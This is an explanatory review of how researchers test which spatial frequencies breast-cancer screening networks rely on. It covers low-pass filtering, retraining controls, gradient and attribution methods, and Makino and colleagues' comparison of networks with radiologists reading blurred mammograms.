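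By this standard, low-pass filtering hurt DMV about as much as noise did (−0.01) and hurt GMIC much less than noise did (+0.10). The team concluded that GMIC was significantly more robust to low-pass filtering than DMV. But 0.09 of the 0.11 gap between these results comes from GMIC's greater sensitivity to noise, and only 0.02 comes from the networks' responses to the filter. Matched noise lowered DMV's score by 0.05, to 0.78, and GMIC's by 0.14, to 0.77, while filtering lowered them by 0.06 and 0.04. The paper prints no margins of error, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 may be chance.

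A more basic objection is that the noise disrupts high frequencies more than low ones. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, note that Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, while images have most of their power in the low ones. Most of the available frequencies are also high. In a square image with 0.1 mm pixels, a circle of radius 2 cycles per millimetre covers only 13% of the frequency plane, so 87% of the noise power falls in the band the low-pass filter would remove. With a cutoff of 0.5 cycles per millimetre, the share is over 99%.

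The baseline therefore degrades much the same detail as the filter: the filter removes it, and the noise masks it with random variation of nearly equal power. Because the power of breast tissue falls steeply with frequency, the noise is far stronger than the tissue's finest detail. A network that relied entirely on faint microcalcifications could lose as much accuracy from the noise as from the filter, so the difference would be close to zero. DMV's difference of −0.01 is compatible with heavy use of the high band or no use of it.

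Yin and colleagues used a better design for photographs, keeping the norm of the noise fixed while varying its frequency band. When the noise was confined to the lowest frequencies, an ordinary network made less than half as many errors as networks trained with noisy or deliberately perturbed images. Under high-frequency noise, the ordinary network did far worse than the others. The same approach would give a baseline for each band in mammograms, but noise of equal norm would not be equally difficult in every band, because noise that is conspicuous at 2 cycles per millimetre would be hidden by the tissue at 0.1.

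### Retraining on filtered images

Noise cannot separate unfamiliar input from missing information, but retraining can do part of the job. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a filter and a cutoff.
2. Filter every image in the training, validation and test sets in the same way.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the filtered images, ideally several times from different random starting points.
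4. Compare its AUC on filtered images with that of the original network on unfiltered ones.

The new network was trained on filtered images, so they are familiar to it. If it still does worse than the original network, the filter has probably removed something the task needed.

Write $A$ for an AUC, with one subscript for the training images and one for the test images, where $U$ means unfiltered and $F$ filtered. The drop from the ordinary filtering test then splits into two parts:

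$$A_{UU} - A_{UF} = (A_{UU} - A_{FF}) + (A_{FF} - A_{UF})$$

The first bracket is the loss that retraining cannot recover, and the second is the loss it recovers. The same sum works for error rates with the signs reversed. In Jo and Bengio's experiment on photographs, low-pass filtering raised the error rate by 18.15 percentage points. Retraining removed 16.30 points of that increase and left 1.85.

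Calling the first bracket "lost information" and the second "distribution shift" would overstate what the second bracket measures. If the original network used fine detail and the new one learned to do without it, the loss from removing that detail would also appear in the second bracket.

Oleszkiewicz and colleagues ran this control for low-pass filtering only on GMIC, and its accuracy still fell as the filter became more severe. They plot the result without printing the values, so readers cannot calculate the two brackets from the paper. They concluded that high frequencies carry features that generalise in breast cancer screening, and suggested microcalcifications as an explanation.

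It is reasonable to conclude that the high band carries some predictive information, because their filter was ideal and left no weakened remnant for the new network to amplify. However, the paper doesn't specify whether the team also filtered the images for the first stage of training, on radiologists' ratings. If the team didn't, some of the remaining loss could still come from the mismatch.

All the exams came from one institution, so the experiment shows only that the information generalised to other patients there. Suppose one of its scanners produced a distinctive grain and was used in a clinic with older patients, who have more cancer. The grain would then predict cancer in both the training and test sets. Filtering it out would lower the AUC even after retraining, just as filtering out microcalcifications would.

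Pooling lesion types also hides which type accounts for the loss. When all cancers are compared with the same set of healthy cases, the overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for each type of cancer, weighted by that type's share of the cancers. Suppose 40% of the cancers appear as microcalcifications. The overall AUC would fall by 0.04 if the AUC for these cancers fell by 0.10 and the AUC for the rest stayed the same, or if the AUC for the rest fell by about 0.07 and theirs stayed the same. Makino and colleagues later repeated the control separately for microcalcifications and soft tissue lesions, and the results differed.

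Microcalcifications are a good candidate for the missing feature, but Oleszkiewicz and colleagues did not check whether the exams containing them were the ones whose scores got worse.

### Four possible outcomes

With and without retraining, a filtering experiment can end in four ways.

| Original network on filtered images | Retrained network on filtered images | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Loss | The band carries information about the label that the new network could not replace. If the retraining worked well, the original network used some of it. |
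| Loss | No loss | The rest of the image can replace the band. The original network may have used the band, or may only have failed on unfamiliar images. |
| No loss | No loss | The rest of the image can replace the band, and the original network's accuracy does not depend on it. |
| No loss | Loss | The retraining fell short. The original network's own result shows that the filtered images contain enough information. |

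A loss both before and after retraining supports a stronger conclusion than algorithm reliance normally would. If no network of this design can reach an AUC above 0.87 without the band, a network that reaches 0.91 with it must be using the band. But the retrained network gives only a lower limit on the AUC achievable without the band. Poorly chosen training settings, or a design tuned to sharp images, would make the band look more necessary than it is. A loss after retraining but not before it is a warning that this has happened.

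A finding of "no loss" rules out only losses large enough for the test to detect. In the reader study by Makino and colleagues, 62 of the 1,440 breasts had cancer. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.87 on this set has a standard error of about 0.03. Scoring the same cases before and after filtering makes the comparison more precise, but an AUC loss of 0.01 or 0.02 could still easily go unnoticed.

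When the loss disappears with retraining, the original network may still have depended on the high band, although people often infer that it failed only because blurred images were unfamiliar. Suppose, hypothetically, that cancerous masses are always both brighter and sharper at the border than harmless ones, and that either sign alone gives an AUC of 0.92. A network that uses only the border relies on the high band for its entire diagnosis, so blurring reduces it to guessing. Retraining restores the AUC to 0.92 because the new network learns to use brightness instead.

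Another network uses only brightness, but divides it by the amount of fine grain in the image to correct for differences in exposure. Blurring removes the grain, so the division produces erratic scores and the AUC falls. Retraining restores the AUC to 0.92 here too. This network got no information about the disease from the high band, yet its results look the same as those of the network that used the border.

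An unchanged AUC can also be misleading. If a network gives a high score whenever it finds either a mass or microcalcifications, and most patients with microcalcifications also have a mass, removing the high band will barely change the ranking. The network still uses microcalcifications, but the mass alone is enough for a high score. To detect this, researchers would have to remove both signs or test on patients who have only one.

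### Swapping a band instead of deleting it

The scrambling used to measure model reliance suggests a way to tell the two made-up networks apart. Fisher and colleagues replace a variable's value with the value from another, randomly chosen case instead of deleting it. For images, one could combine the low frequencies of one mammogram with the high frequencies of another. The combined image would have a normal amount of grain, so the network that corrects for exposure would give almost the same score as before. The score of the network that uses the border would change depending on which mammogram supplied the high frequencies.

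However, swapping also creates unfamiliar inputs, because the borders of one patient's tissue would lie across another patient's breast. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) illustrates the general problem with a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy status tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women, and the model must extrapolate for pregnant men because its training data contain none.

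In a simulation with ten variables, five had equal influence on the outcome, and two of those five were strongly correlated with each other. Scrambling variables in random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a variable with 20% more influence. Methods that retrained the model ranked the pair below the other three, because each correlated variable can partly stand in for the other.

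Frequency bands in an image are also correlated, since a single edge contributes to both low and high frequencies. By analogy, filtering or swapping a band without retraining the network would tend to overstate the band's importance, and retraining would tend to understate it. The two results would then give a range for the band's importance. Hooker and Mentch studied tabular data, not images, so this is only a plausible expectation.

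*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) finds extrapolation errors in all non-trivial approaches to variable importance. Its remedies include a conditional form of model reliance, in which the replacement value has to be plausible given the other variables. For mammograms, the equivalent might be to replace an image's high frequencies with those from a breast of similar size and density, imaged on the same machine. That would reduce the mismatch between the two breasts' borders but could not remove it.

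### Narrower filters and added waves

A single cutoff shows only roughly which frequencies a network depends on, so researchers also use band-pass filters, which keep only one range of frequencies, and notch filters, which remove only a narrow range. Moving the notch along the spectrum gives a curve of accuracy against frequency. A notch can also target a known artefact, such as the stripes of an anti-scatter grid.

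Testing with narrow notches can miss a network's dependence on information that neighbouring frequencies share. A microcalcification spreads over a wide band, so it might stay visible whichever notch is applied, and the network's performance might never drop even if it depends completely on the microcalcification. Narrow filters also cause long ripples. Removing a strip 0.1 cycles per millimetre wide with a sharp-edged filter disturbs the image over distances of about 10 mm, which alters the appearance of tissue far from any lesion.

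Band-pass tests show whether a frequency band is sufficient for the task. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on severely filtered ImageNet photographs, which fall into 1,000 categories, so chance accuracy is 0.1%. Accuracy was above 30% with only low frequencies, when the pictures looked like blobs of colour, and about 50% with only high frequencies, which were nearly invisible to people. Either band alone is therefore enough for much of the task, but these results don't show whether a network that receives the whole picture would use both bands, or how it would combine them.

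Another approach is to add a wave to the image and record how often the network's answer changes. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) reports that faint waves at certain frequencies often changed the answers of convolutional networks, while changes to single pixels almost never did. Yin and colleagues plotted the error rate for each added wave as a heat map. Their ordinary networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies.

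These maps show which frequencies easily disturb a network, but an added stripe can upset the network's score even at a frequency it never uses for diagnosis. The effect of a disturbance also depends on more than its frequency. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that matched artificial fog in average strength at each frequency but differed in how its waves lined up. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves but less accurate on fog. In the heaviest fog, its accuracy was 46%, compared with 74% for an ordinary network.

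### Gradients by frequency

Gradient methods avoid altering the image by any noticeable amount. The gradient gives, for each pixel, how fast the network's error would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, prove that the Fourier transform of this map gives the gradient with respect to each wave, provided that the transform uses a scaling that preserves total power. They then add up the power in rings around the zero frequency:

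$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k} |G(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1} |G(u,v)|^2}$$

Here $G$ is the transformed gradient, $r$ is the distance from the centre rounded to a whole number, and $P_k$ is the share of the gradient's power at $k$ cycles per image. Averaging over many images gives a profile of the network. The profiles varied with the dataset, the training method and the network's design.

In *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging*, Lu, Juodelyte and colleagues (2024) applied a similar measure to lung CT and knee MRI. They compared networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs with networks pretrained on RadImageNet, a large collection of radiological images. The ImageNet networks had stronger gradients at middle and high frequencies. The team also added noise or denoising artefacts in those bands, matching them to the diagnosis in the training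 set but not in the test set. These misled the ImageNet networks more than the RadImageNet networks.

The team then reversed the pattern by altering the images used for initial training. Flattening the spectrum of the RadImageNet images raised the high-frequency gradients, and the resulting network began to rely on the artefact. Removing fine detail from ImageNet had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the gradient profile has some effect on the network's behaviour, although the team also had to merge the filtered ImageNet's categories into three, so more than frequency changed in that experiment.

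The two papers' profiles are not directly comparable. Krishnamachari and colleagues sum the power in each ring, so a gradient with equal power at every frequency would seem ten times as strong at 100 cycles per image as at 10, because outer rings contain more waves. Lu and colleagues integrate over angle without counting the extra waves, so the same gradient would give a flat line.

A gradient also measures the response to a wave of fixed size, regardless of how strong that wave is in the image. In breast tissue, waves at 1 cycle per millimetre are about 30 times weaker than waves at 0.1, so if a network had equal gradients at both frequencies, the finer waves would affect its output much less. Hooker and Mentch warn that gradients can be small at every real image even when the output jumps at a threshold between them. For example, a network that gives a high score once it has found three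 specks might show almost no gradient in images with no specks or with ten.

### Attribution to individual waves

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of one image contributed to its score. If $c_j$ is the strength of wave $j$ in the image, then

$$c_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial c_j}$$

approximates how much the score would fall without that wave. Multiplying by $c_j$ takes account of how much of the wave is present, which the plain gradient leaves out.

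A Fourier wave runs across the whole image, so a Fourier-based measure cannot distinguish a speck in a suspicious cluster from noise in the corner. Wavelets are short bursts of a wave, each with a position as well as a scale. Krishnamachari and colleagues note that their proof also covers wavelet transforms that preserve total power. In principle, a wavelet map of a mammogram could show that a score came from fine detail within a radiologist's region of interest. Wavelets measure frequency less precisely, since a short burst covers a wider band than a long wave.

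The formula assumes that the score changes in proportion to each wave. If a network needs only one of two signs, removing either one alone does not change the score, and the method may give both a contribution near zero. Each map also covers only one image, so dozens of maps that highlight microcalcifications would not rule out that the network relies on a scanner trace in other patients.

### Contrast tests from vision science

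Vision scientists find the lowest contrast at which a person can detect striped patches of each spatial frequency. The inverse of that threshold, plotted against frequency, is the contrast sensitivity function. It peaks at a few cycles per degree of visual angle and falls on either side.

Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran tests of this kind on 45 image encoders, the parts of large models that turn a picture into numbers, in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*. An encoder does not output whether it detected a pattern, so the team measured the angle between its outputs for a patterned image and a plain one. None of the encoders matched the human curve for detection. They came closest to human results on masking, where one pattern lies on top of another.

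The result depends partly on the team's choices. They chose the angle because it agreed with human data better than the other measures they tried. They also assumed 60 pixels per degree of vision, and acknowledge that this value is arbitrary and that another would shift the curve along the frequency axis. Mammograms avoid this problem because each pixel has a known width in the breast.

Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, avoided choosing a distance measure by asking the models directly. They showed each model filtered noise and asked, in 25 different wordings, whether it could see a pattern. Some models' answers depended heavily on the wording. The contrast sensitivity curves of two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL correlated with the human curve at 0.86 and 0.31.

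The threshold was the contrast at which a model answered "yes" half the time. A model that tends to answer "yes" will therefore seem more sensitive. The fitted curve does not correct for this, because it has no term for "yes" answers to a blank image. Asking the model which of two images contains the pattern would largely remove this bias.

A masking test would be more relevant to a mammography network than a test on a plain grey background, because real mammograms have tissue in the background. Researchers could insert a microcalcification into normal mammograms at increasing contrast and record the contrast at which the network's score begins to rise. This would show that the network can respond to such a speck in real tissue, though its scores for actual patients might still depend on other features.

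## Comparing networks and radiologists on the same filtered mammograms

A network's response to blurring is easier to interpret when compared with that of radiologists reading the same blurred images. Makino and colleagues made this comparison for breast cancer screening and concluded that, for soft tissue lesions, networks rely on high frequencies that radiologists ignore. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because retraining removed most of the networks' loss in performance and the radiologists' apparently stable performance is based on about 30 cancers.

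### The reading experiment

The team took 720 exams from the test set of the New York University (NYU) collection that Oleszkiewicz and colleagues had also used. Of the 1,440 breasts, 62 had cancer, 356 had a benign finding and 1,022 had no biopsy. Each exam came in nine versions, one unfiltered and eight with Gaussian low-pass filters at cutoff wavelengths from 0.17 to 4 mm. A smooth speck about 0.25 mm wide keeps 93% of its peak contrast under the lightest filter and about 2% under the heaviest. A smooth mass 12 mm wide keeps 98% under the heaviest filter.

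Ten radiologists with varying levels of experience read all 720 exams. Each radiologist saw each exam once, at a randomly chosen filter level, and judged whether each breast contained a malignant lesion. Showing a reader the same exam at several levels would have given more data, but the answers would probably have influenced one another. With only one reading per radiologist, many exams had no reading at some levels. On average, an exam got 1.1 readings at each level, and the chance that nobody read it at a given level was $(8/9)^{10}$, or 31%.

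Testing a network on one image doesn't affect its later predictions, so the team could run every exam through the networks at every filtering level. They trained five copies each of DMV and GMIC from different starting weights. Radiologists zoom in on suspicious patches, as GMIC does, and compare views, as DMV does. The team reached the same conclusions with both designs, which suggests that neither zooming nor comparing views accounts for the results. However, no network in the study combined the two.

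### A statistical model to fill the gaps

With so many missing readings, the team could not simply calculate each radiologist's accuracy at each filter level. They fitted a model in which the probability that reader $r$ calls breast $n$ malignant at filter level $s$ is

$$p_{r,s}^{(n)} = \sigma\left(b_g + \mu^{(n)} + \gamma_{s,g} + \nu_{r,g}\right)$$

The logistic function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, turns any number into a probability. The four terms inside it are:

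- $b_g$, the baseline for lesion group $g$, which is higher if readers tend to call that kind of lesion malignant;
- $\mu^{(n)}$, how much more or less suspicious breast $n$ looks than others in its group;
- $\gamma_{s,g}$, the effect of filter level $s$ on lesions in group $g$;
- $\nu_{r,g}$, reader $r$'s own tendency to call lesions in that group malignant.

If the other three terms add up to 0.85, the probability is 70% with no filter effect and 46% when $\gamma$ is −1. Adding a constant to every $\gamma$ in a group and subtracting it from $b_g$ changes none of the probabilities, so the data can only show how $\gamma$ differs between filter levels.

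Every breast belongs to one of five groups: clear microcalcifications, clear soft tissue lesions, ambiguous cases, cancers that the mammogram doesn't show, and breasts without a biopsy. The team fitted the model to all five groups but compared radiologists with networks only on the first two. They tried several versions and kept the one with the highest marginal likelihood, which measures fit while penalising needless complexity.

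A network gives a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. The team calibrated the scores so that about 30% of the cases with a score of 0.3 should be malignant, then counted each 0.3 as three tenths of a yes and seven tenths of a no. This makes the networks' answers more finely graded than the radiologists'. If a radiologist's certainty drops from 90% to 60%, the answer is probably still yes and the drop isn't recorded, whereas the same drop in a network's score is recorded in full.

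The model yields two outcomes. *Predictive confidence* is the average estimate of $\gamma$. Despite its name, for radiologists it reflects how often they answer "malignant", whether or not they are right. *Class separability* measures how well the answers distinguish cancers from other cases. To calculate it, the team drew simulated answers from the fitted model for every combination of reader, breast and filter level, and did the same for the networks to keep the treatment equal. They then took the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance between the two sets of answers:

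$$\text{KS} = \max_x \left|F_{+}(x) - F_{-}(x)\right|$$

Here $F_{+}(x)$ is the share of malignant cases with a score of at most $x$, and $F_{-}(x)$ is the corresponding share of nonmalignant cases. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. With yes-or-no answers, it is the difference between two percentages. For example, readers who call 70% of cancers and 10% of other breasts malignant have a KS distance of 0.60.

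### Results by lesion type

| | Radiologists | Networks trained on unfiltered images | Networks trained on equally filtered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcalcifications: confidence | Falls, then levels off under severe filters | Falls, and keeps falling under severe filters | Falls slightly less |
| Microcalcifications: separability | Falls under mild filters, then levels off | Steady under mild filters, falls under severe ones | Falls slightly less |
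| Soft tissue lesions: confidence | Almost no change | Falls | Falls less |
| Soft tissue lesions: separability | Almost no change | Falls | Almost no change |

On microcalcifications, the radiologists' separability declined steadily under the milder filters and then levelled off, which would make sense if the specks were no longer visible by then. The networks' separability held steady at first, then declined, and kept declining after the radiologists' had levelled off. Makino and colleagues argued in a November 2020 preprint that these different curves meant that networks and radiologists use different high frequencies to detect microcalcifications, but in the published paper they call the question inconclusive.

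The later wording fits the data better. The test set has only 26 malignant microcalcification findings, which gives about 29 readings per filter level across all ten radiologists, too few to infer much from the shape of a curve. A loss shared by networks and radiologists would also not show that they use the same features, since blurring removes other fine detail along with the microcalcifications.

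For soft tissue lesions, filtering lowered the networks' confidence and separability but had almost no effect on the radiologists. Based on this result, Makino and colleagues' main conclusion was that networks and radiologists use different features for these lesions.

When the team pooled both lesion types, the difference disappeared, and radiologists and networks seemed about equally robust to filtering. The team describes this as Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within subgroups vanishes or reverses when they are combined. For example, suppose a filter lowers the radiologists' separability by 0.20 on microcalcifications and not at all on soft tissue lesions, while it lowers the networks' by 0.10 on both. If the two types are equally common, the pooled loss is 0.10 for both radiologists and networks.

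In the best-known examples of the paradox, a treatment has better results than its rival in both mild and severe cases but worse results overall, because doctors gave it mostly to severe cases. Such a reversal requires different mixtures of cases. Here the radiologists and networks read the same exams, so the pooled results could match only if two opposite differences cancelled out. If the networks lost more than the radiologists on soft tissue lesions and about as much overall, the radiologists probably lost more on microcalcifications. That fits the results under the mild filters, where only the radiologists got worse. The inference is rough because the model doesn't simply average the two groups, but it suggests that the microcalcification results may also contain a difference.

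### What retraining does to the claim

Krzysztof Geras, the paper's last author, stated the conclusion strongly in an article from the Association of American Universities, referring to "tiny details in mammograms that are seen as irrelevant by radiologists". Imaging Technology News (2022) printed the same statement with the explanation that radiologists relied mainly on brightness and shape. The study did not test brightness or shape separately, so that explanation is an inference from what remains visible after blurring.

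The networks in the main comparison were trained only on unfiltered mammograms. Makino and colleagues therefore repeated the test with networks trained and tested on images with the same filter. For microcalcifications, this helped only slightly, and the statistical evidence of a loss under the two most severe filters was no weaker than before. The team attributes the remaining loss to missing information. For soft tissue lesions, separability became nearly constant across the filters, even the severe ones, and the loss of confidence shrank. The team attributes the original loss on these lesions mainly to distribution shift and concludes that their high frequencies are largely dispensable.

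If distribution shift explains most of the loss, it is no longer clear that the networks used different features from the radiologists. Two networks could both lose accuracy under blur and recover with retraining, even if one judged masses by their borders and the other judged them by brightness but needed a normal amount of grain. Only the network that relied on borders would have used a different feature from a radiologist who relies on brightness.

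In the preprint, Makino and colleagues called the networks' high-frequency features for soft tissue lesions spurious because radiologists manage without them. That does not follow, because radiologists can do without a real sign of disease when another sign leads them to the same conclusion. To explain the difference, the team proposed that networks rely heavily on the borders of lesions, while radiologists make more use of the bright interior. A border is part of the lesion, so a network that used it would be using a real sign of disease, though perhaps a fragile one. The team pointed out that dense breast tissue often hides borders, so such a network might fail in a population with denser breasts than those in its training set.

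The published paper drops the word "spurious" and the border hypothesis. It suggests instead that the difference may come from built-in tendencies of networks, such as a preference for texture over shape. Neither version tests its explanation directly. The border hypothesis would be easier to check, by comparing accuracy on dense and less dense breasts or by blurring only a narrow strip along each border.

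A clinic may care more about the loss in performance than about its cause. Patients sometimes move during the exposure, which blurs the mammogram, and a network trained only on sharp images could miss a mass that a radiologist would still recognise. Makino and colleagues expect their results for Gaussian filtering to carry over to motion blur because networks respond similarly to different kinds of blur. If so, retraining on filtered images would be a practical remedy as well as an experimental control. The team notes that the retrained networks were more robust than the radiologists on microcalcifications.

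### How fair the comparison is

People and networks process the same images under different conditions. For example, the eye sees fine detail only near the centre of gaze, whereas a network usually processes the whole image at one resolution. Makino and colleagues cite an argument from cognitive science that such comparisons should concern competence (what a system is capable of), not merely performance on a particular test. They could not make the conditions identical, so they compared only how filtering changed each group's results relative to its own results on unfiltered images. The title of HealthITAnalytics' *AI May Be More Prone to Errors in Image-Based Diagnoses Than Clinicians* makes the direct comparison that this design was meant to avoid.

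Comparing each group with its own baseline removes differences in overall skill, but not differences in how well each group copes with unfamiliar images. Retraining radiologists on thousands of blurred mammograms is impractical, so the team considers it debatable whether ordinary or retrained networks make the fairer comparison. They report both and state that their main conclusions do not depend on the choice. That is hard to reconcile with their results for soft tissue lesions. They observe that filtering leaves class separability largely unaffected for both radiologists and retrained networks, so whether radiologists and networks differ on these lesions depends on which networks are used.

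The radiologists may also have been able to compensate for the blur, because they could choose their own equipment and viewing techniques, and a Gaussian filter weakens fine detail gradually instead of cutting it off. A radiologist who notices that an image is blurred can zoom in, look longer or discount the softness of a border, while an ordinary network applies the same calculation as before. The radiologists and the network could therefore rely on the same features and still produce different curves, because they tolerate different amounts of blur.

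A simpler possibility is that the radiologists did not notice the filtering. The team addresses this by citing an earlier study in which radiologists began to see simulated motion blur at 0.4 mm of movement. Three of the eight filters, at 0.17, 0.2 and 0.33 mm, are below that figure, and the team says its conclusions would stand without them.

However, the 0.4 mm in that study is a distance moved, while the filters' severity is measured as a wavelength. Movement of 0.4 mm in a straight line smears a point with a standard deviation of about 0.12 mm. A Gaussian filter with a cutoff wavelength of 0.4 mm spreads the point by only 0.06 mm, and would need a wavelength of about 0.7 mm to match the movement. A filter with a cutoff slightly above 0.4 mm might therefore have gone unnoticed too. The heaviest filters had cutoffs far above 0.7 mm, so the blur being too slight to see cannot explain the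 radiologists' results with those filters.

### How much thirty cancers can show

The claim that radiologists ignore the high frequencies of soft tissue lesions depends on finding no effect, and a small study can easily miss a real one. The test set contains 21 malignant masses, 12 malignant asymmetries and 4 malignant architectural distortions. Makino and colleagues count these 37 findings as only 30 cases, presumably because some breasts had more than one finding. Each of ten radiologists read every case once, at one of nine levels, giving about 33 readings of malignant soft tissue lesions per level.

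Suppose the radiologists recognise 70% of these cancers on unfiltered images. With 33 readings at each of two levels, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 22 percentage points, so a drop from 70% to 50% could be due to chance. Grouping the unfiltered images with the three mildest filters, and comparing them with the five heavier filters combined, reduces the margin to about 10 points. These figures are approximate because the same 30 lesions recur at every level.

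An effect was much easier to detect in the networks than in the radiologists. Five copies of a design gave 150 scores for these lesions at each level, always for the same lesions, so each lesion served as its own comparison. An equal loss in both groups could therefore appear clearly in the networks and remain hidden in the radiologists. The appropriate test would compare the change in the networks with the change in the radiologists, but in the main text the team tests each group only against its own unfiltered baseline.

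The statistical model makes up for some of the missing data by including benign lesions. It defines groups by lesion type, not diagnosis, so the 129 benign soft tissue findings also help to estimate $\gamma$. This requires assuming that a filter affects malignant and benign lesions of the same type equally on the model's scale.

That assumption could hide a loss in how well readers separate malignant from benign findings. If blurring made readers miss 3 more of the 30 cancers and raise 3 more false alarms among the 129 benign findings, the number of "malignant" answers would stay the same and the estimate of $\gamma$ would stay near zero. The simulated answers come from the same model, so they would show almost no loss of separability even though the readers' detection rate had fallen by 10 percentage points. The networks' results went through the same model and could hide a similar loss,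 but the team had complete scores for the networks and could have measured their accuracy directly.

The reported certainty may also be overstated. The p-values for separability come from comparing KS distances at two filter levels, and those distances are calculated from simulated answers. If the team treated each simulation as a separate observation, running more simulations would make the p-values smaller without adding any patients. The team also fitted the model with an approximation that treats the model's terms as independent of one another, which usually makes estimates look more precise than they are.

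The motion blur study that the team cites for the 0.4 mm threshold found that blurring can make radiologists worse at detecting malignant lesions, which is some further reason to doubt that they are immune to blur. The NYU Data Catalog lists the radiologists' and networks' predictions as free to download, so anyone could estimate separate filter effects for malignant and benign lesions and test directly whether radiologists and networks responded differently. Such an analysis would still have only 30 malignant soft tissue cases.

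### Filtering inside and outside the radiologists' marks

Makino and colleagues then asked which parts of the image contain the high-frequency detail that the networks use. Seven radiologists read 120 unfiltered exams, including all the malignant exams in the test set. When they diagnosed cancer in a breast, they drew up to three boxes on each view around the regions they found most suspicious. A square of 250 by 250 pixels in the corner of the image served as a guide to the size of each box.

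The team blurred the inside of the boxes, everything outside them, or the whole image, and measured how networks trained on unfiltered images responded. They did this separately with each radiologist's boxes and averaged the results.

For microcalcifications, mild filtering inside the boxes had about the same effect as mild filtering of the whole image, so at these levels the networks seem to have depended mainly on the regions the radiologists marked. As the filters became more severe, blurring inside the boxes eventually stopped lowering separability, while blurring outside them continued to lower it.

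For soft tissue lesions, blurring the inside lowered separability only a little, and blurring the outside lowered it about as much as blurring the whole image. The team suggests that the high-frequency detail these networks use may be scattered across the image.

In an image of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, half of it filled by the breast, one box covers about 3% of the breast and three cover about 9%, so blurring outside the boxes alters roughly 10 to 30 times as much tissue as blurring inside them. Blurring boxes of the same number and size elsewhere in the breast would control for this difference, but neither the main text nor the preprint with its extended data describes such a control.

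Without the control, the result is compatible with the networks giving the marked regions special weight. If blurring boxes that covered a twentieth of the breast caused a fifth of the total loss, the detail inside would matter nearly five times as much per square millimetre as the detail outside. Filtering outside the boxes would still cause most of the loss because that area is much larger.

Distribution shift is also a problem. Retraining had already suggested that most of the soft tissue loss came from unfamiliar input, and the team ran the box experiment only on networks that had never trained on blurred images. If blur disrupts a network's predictions, it will probably disrupt them more when it covers nearly the whole breast. The experiment may therefore have located where blurring disrupts predictions, which is not necessarily where the network detects signs of disease.

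Breasts without boxes could also have biased the result. The radiologists marked only breasts they considered malignant, and the paper does not explain how the team treated the others. If a radiologist missed a cancer and the team kept that breast in the analysis, inside filtering would leave the image unchanged, and outside filtering would blur all of it, including the lesion. Each such case would make the results of outside filtering more like those of filtering the whole image.

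Blurring inside the boxes caused only a small part of the loss, which counts against the preprint's border hypothesis. At 0.1 mm per pixel, a box is 25 mm wide, enough to contain most masses and their borders. If networks relied mainly on those borders, and the radiologists had marked the right places, blurring inside the boxes should have caused most of the loss.

Even a controlled version of this experiment would show only how the detail the networks use relates to the areas radiologists find most suspicious, because radiologists can use information from other parts of the breast without drawing a box around it. Only NYU or a team with a similar collection could run the equal-area control, since the original mammograms, unlike the predictions, are not public.

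### Later comparisons

DMV and GMIC, which date from 2019 and 2020, both came from the NYU group and were trained on the same collection of exams, so their agreement is limited evidence about networks with other designs or training data. No other team appears to have repeated the experiment with radiologists reading filtered mammograms, so the soft tissue result still depends on this one set of readings.

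A 2024 study of post-mortem CT scans compared people and networks but did not examine spatial frequency. According to a summary by the Japanese science agency JST, it found an inconsistency between human observation and deep learning models in diagnosing drowning. The researchers concluded that networks need a new training method if they are to base their diagnoses on medically valid evidence.

The search experiment by Jonnalagadda and colleagues is closer to mammography. They also tracked the radiologists' eyes as they searched for simulated lesions. The radiologists looked more often and for longer at places where the CNN had raised a false alarm, so at least some of what misled the network also drew their attention. The study was small and involved no filtering. Each radiologist saw only seven single-slice images containing a speck.

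Eye tracking could still improve on the boxes in the NYU experiment. It records where radiologists look even when they decide nothing is wrong, so it would provide regions to filter in healthy breasts and in breasts with cancers the radiologists missed.

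## What makes a feature clinically meaningful

People who worry that networks use different features from radiologists usually assume that the radiologists' features are the right ones. Makino and colleagues justify this by arguing that medicine has developed these features rigorously, so they predict disease for a physiological reason rather than merely correlating with it. "Clinically meaningful" can mean that radiologists have a name for the feature, that it has a biological link to the disease, that it lies at the lesion, or that an expert can see it.

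Microcalcifications meet all four criteria. Radiologists have a vocabulary for their shapes and groupings. Some form when cells in a growing tumour die and calcium collects in the remains. These lie in or beside the tumour, and a radiologist can see them by zooming in. But a feature that meets every criterion can still be a weak predictor of cancer. Most microcalcifications are harmless, and in the test set that Makino and colleagues gave to radiologists, 102 of the 128 microcalcification findings were benign.

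Other features meet only some of the criteria.

| Feature and the disease it might predict | Named by radiologists | Biological link | At the lesion | Visible to an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcalcifications, breast cancer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enlarged lymph node in the armpit, breast cancer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dense breast tissue, breast cancer | Yes | Yes, it raises the risk | Not necessarily | Yes |
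| Calcium in the breast's arteries, breast cancer | Yes | Only through age | No | Yes |
| Surgeon's ink around a mole, melanoma | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| One scanner's noise pattern, any disease | No | No | No | Sometimes |

A feature can have a name in radiology without being clinically meaningful in the way a network uses it. Calcified arteries and breast cancer are both more common in older women, so a network could gain accuracy by raising its cancer score whenever it found calcified arteries. Radiologists know this finding well, but the network would be using it only to estimate the woman's age. Unnamed features can also be meaningful, since every sign in the textbooks predicted disease before anyone named it.

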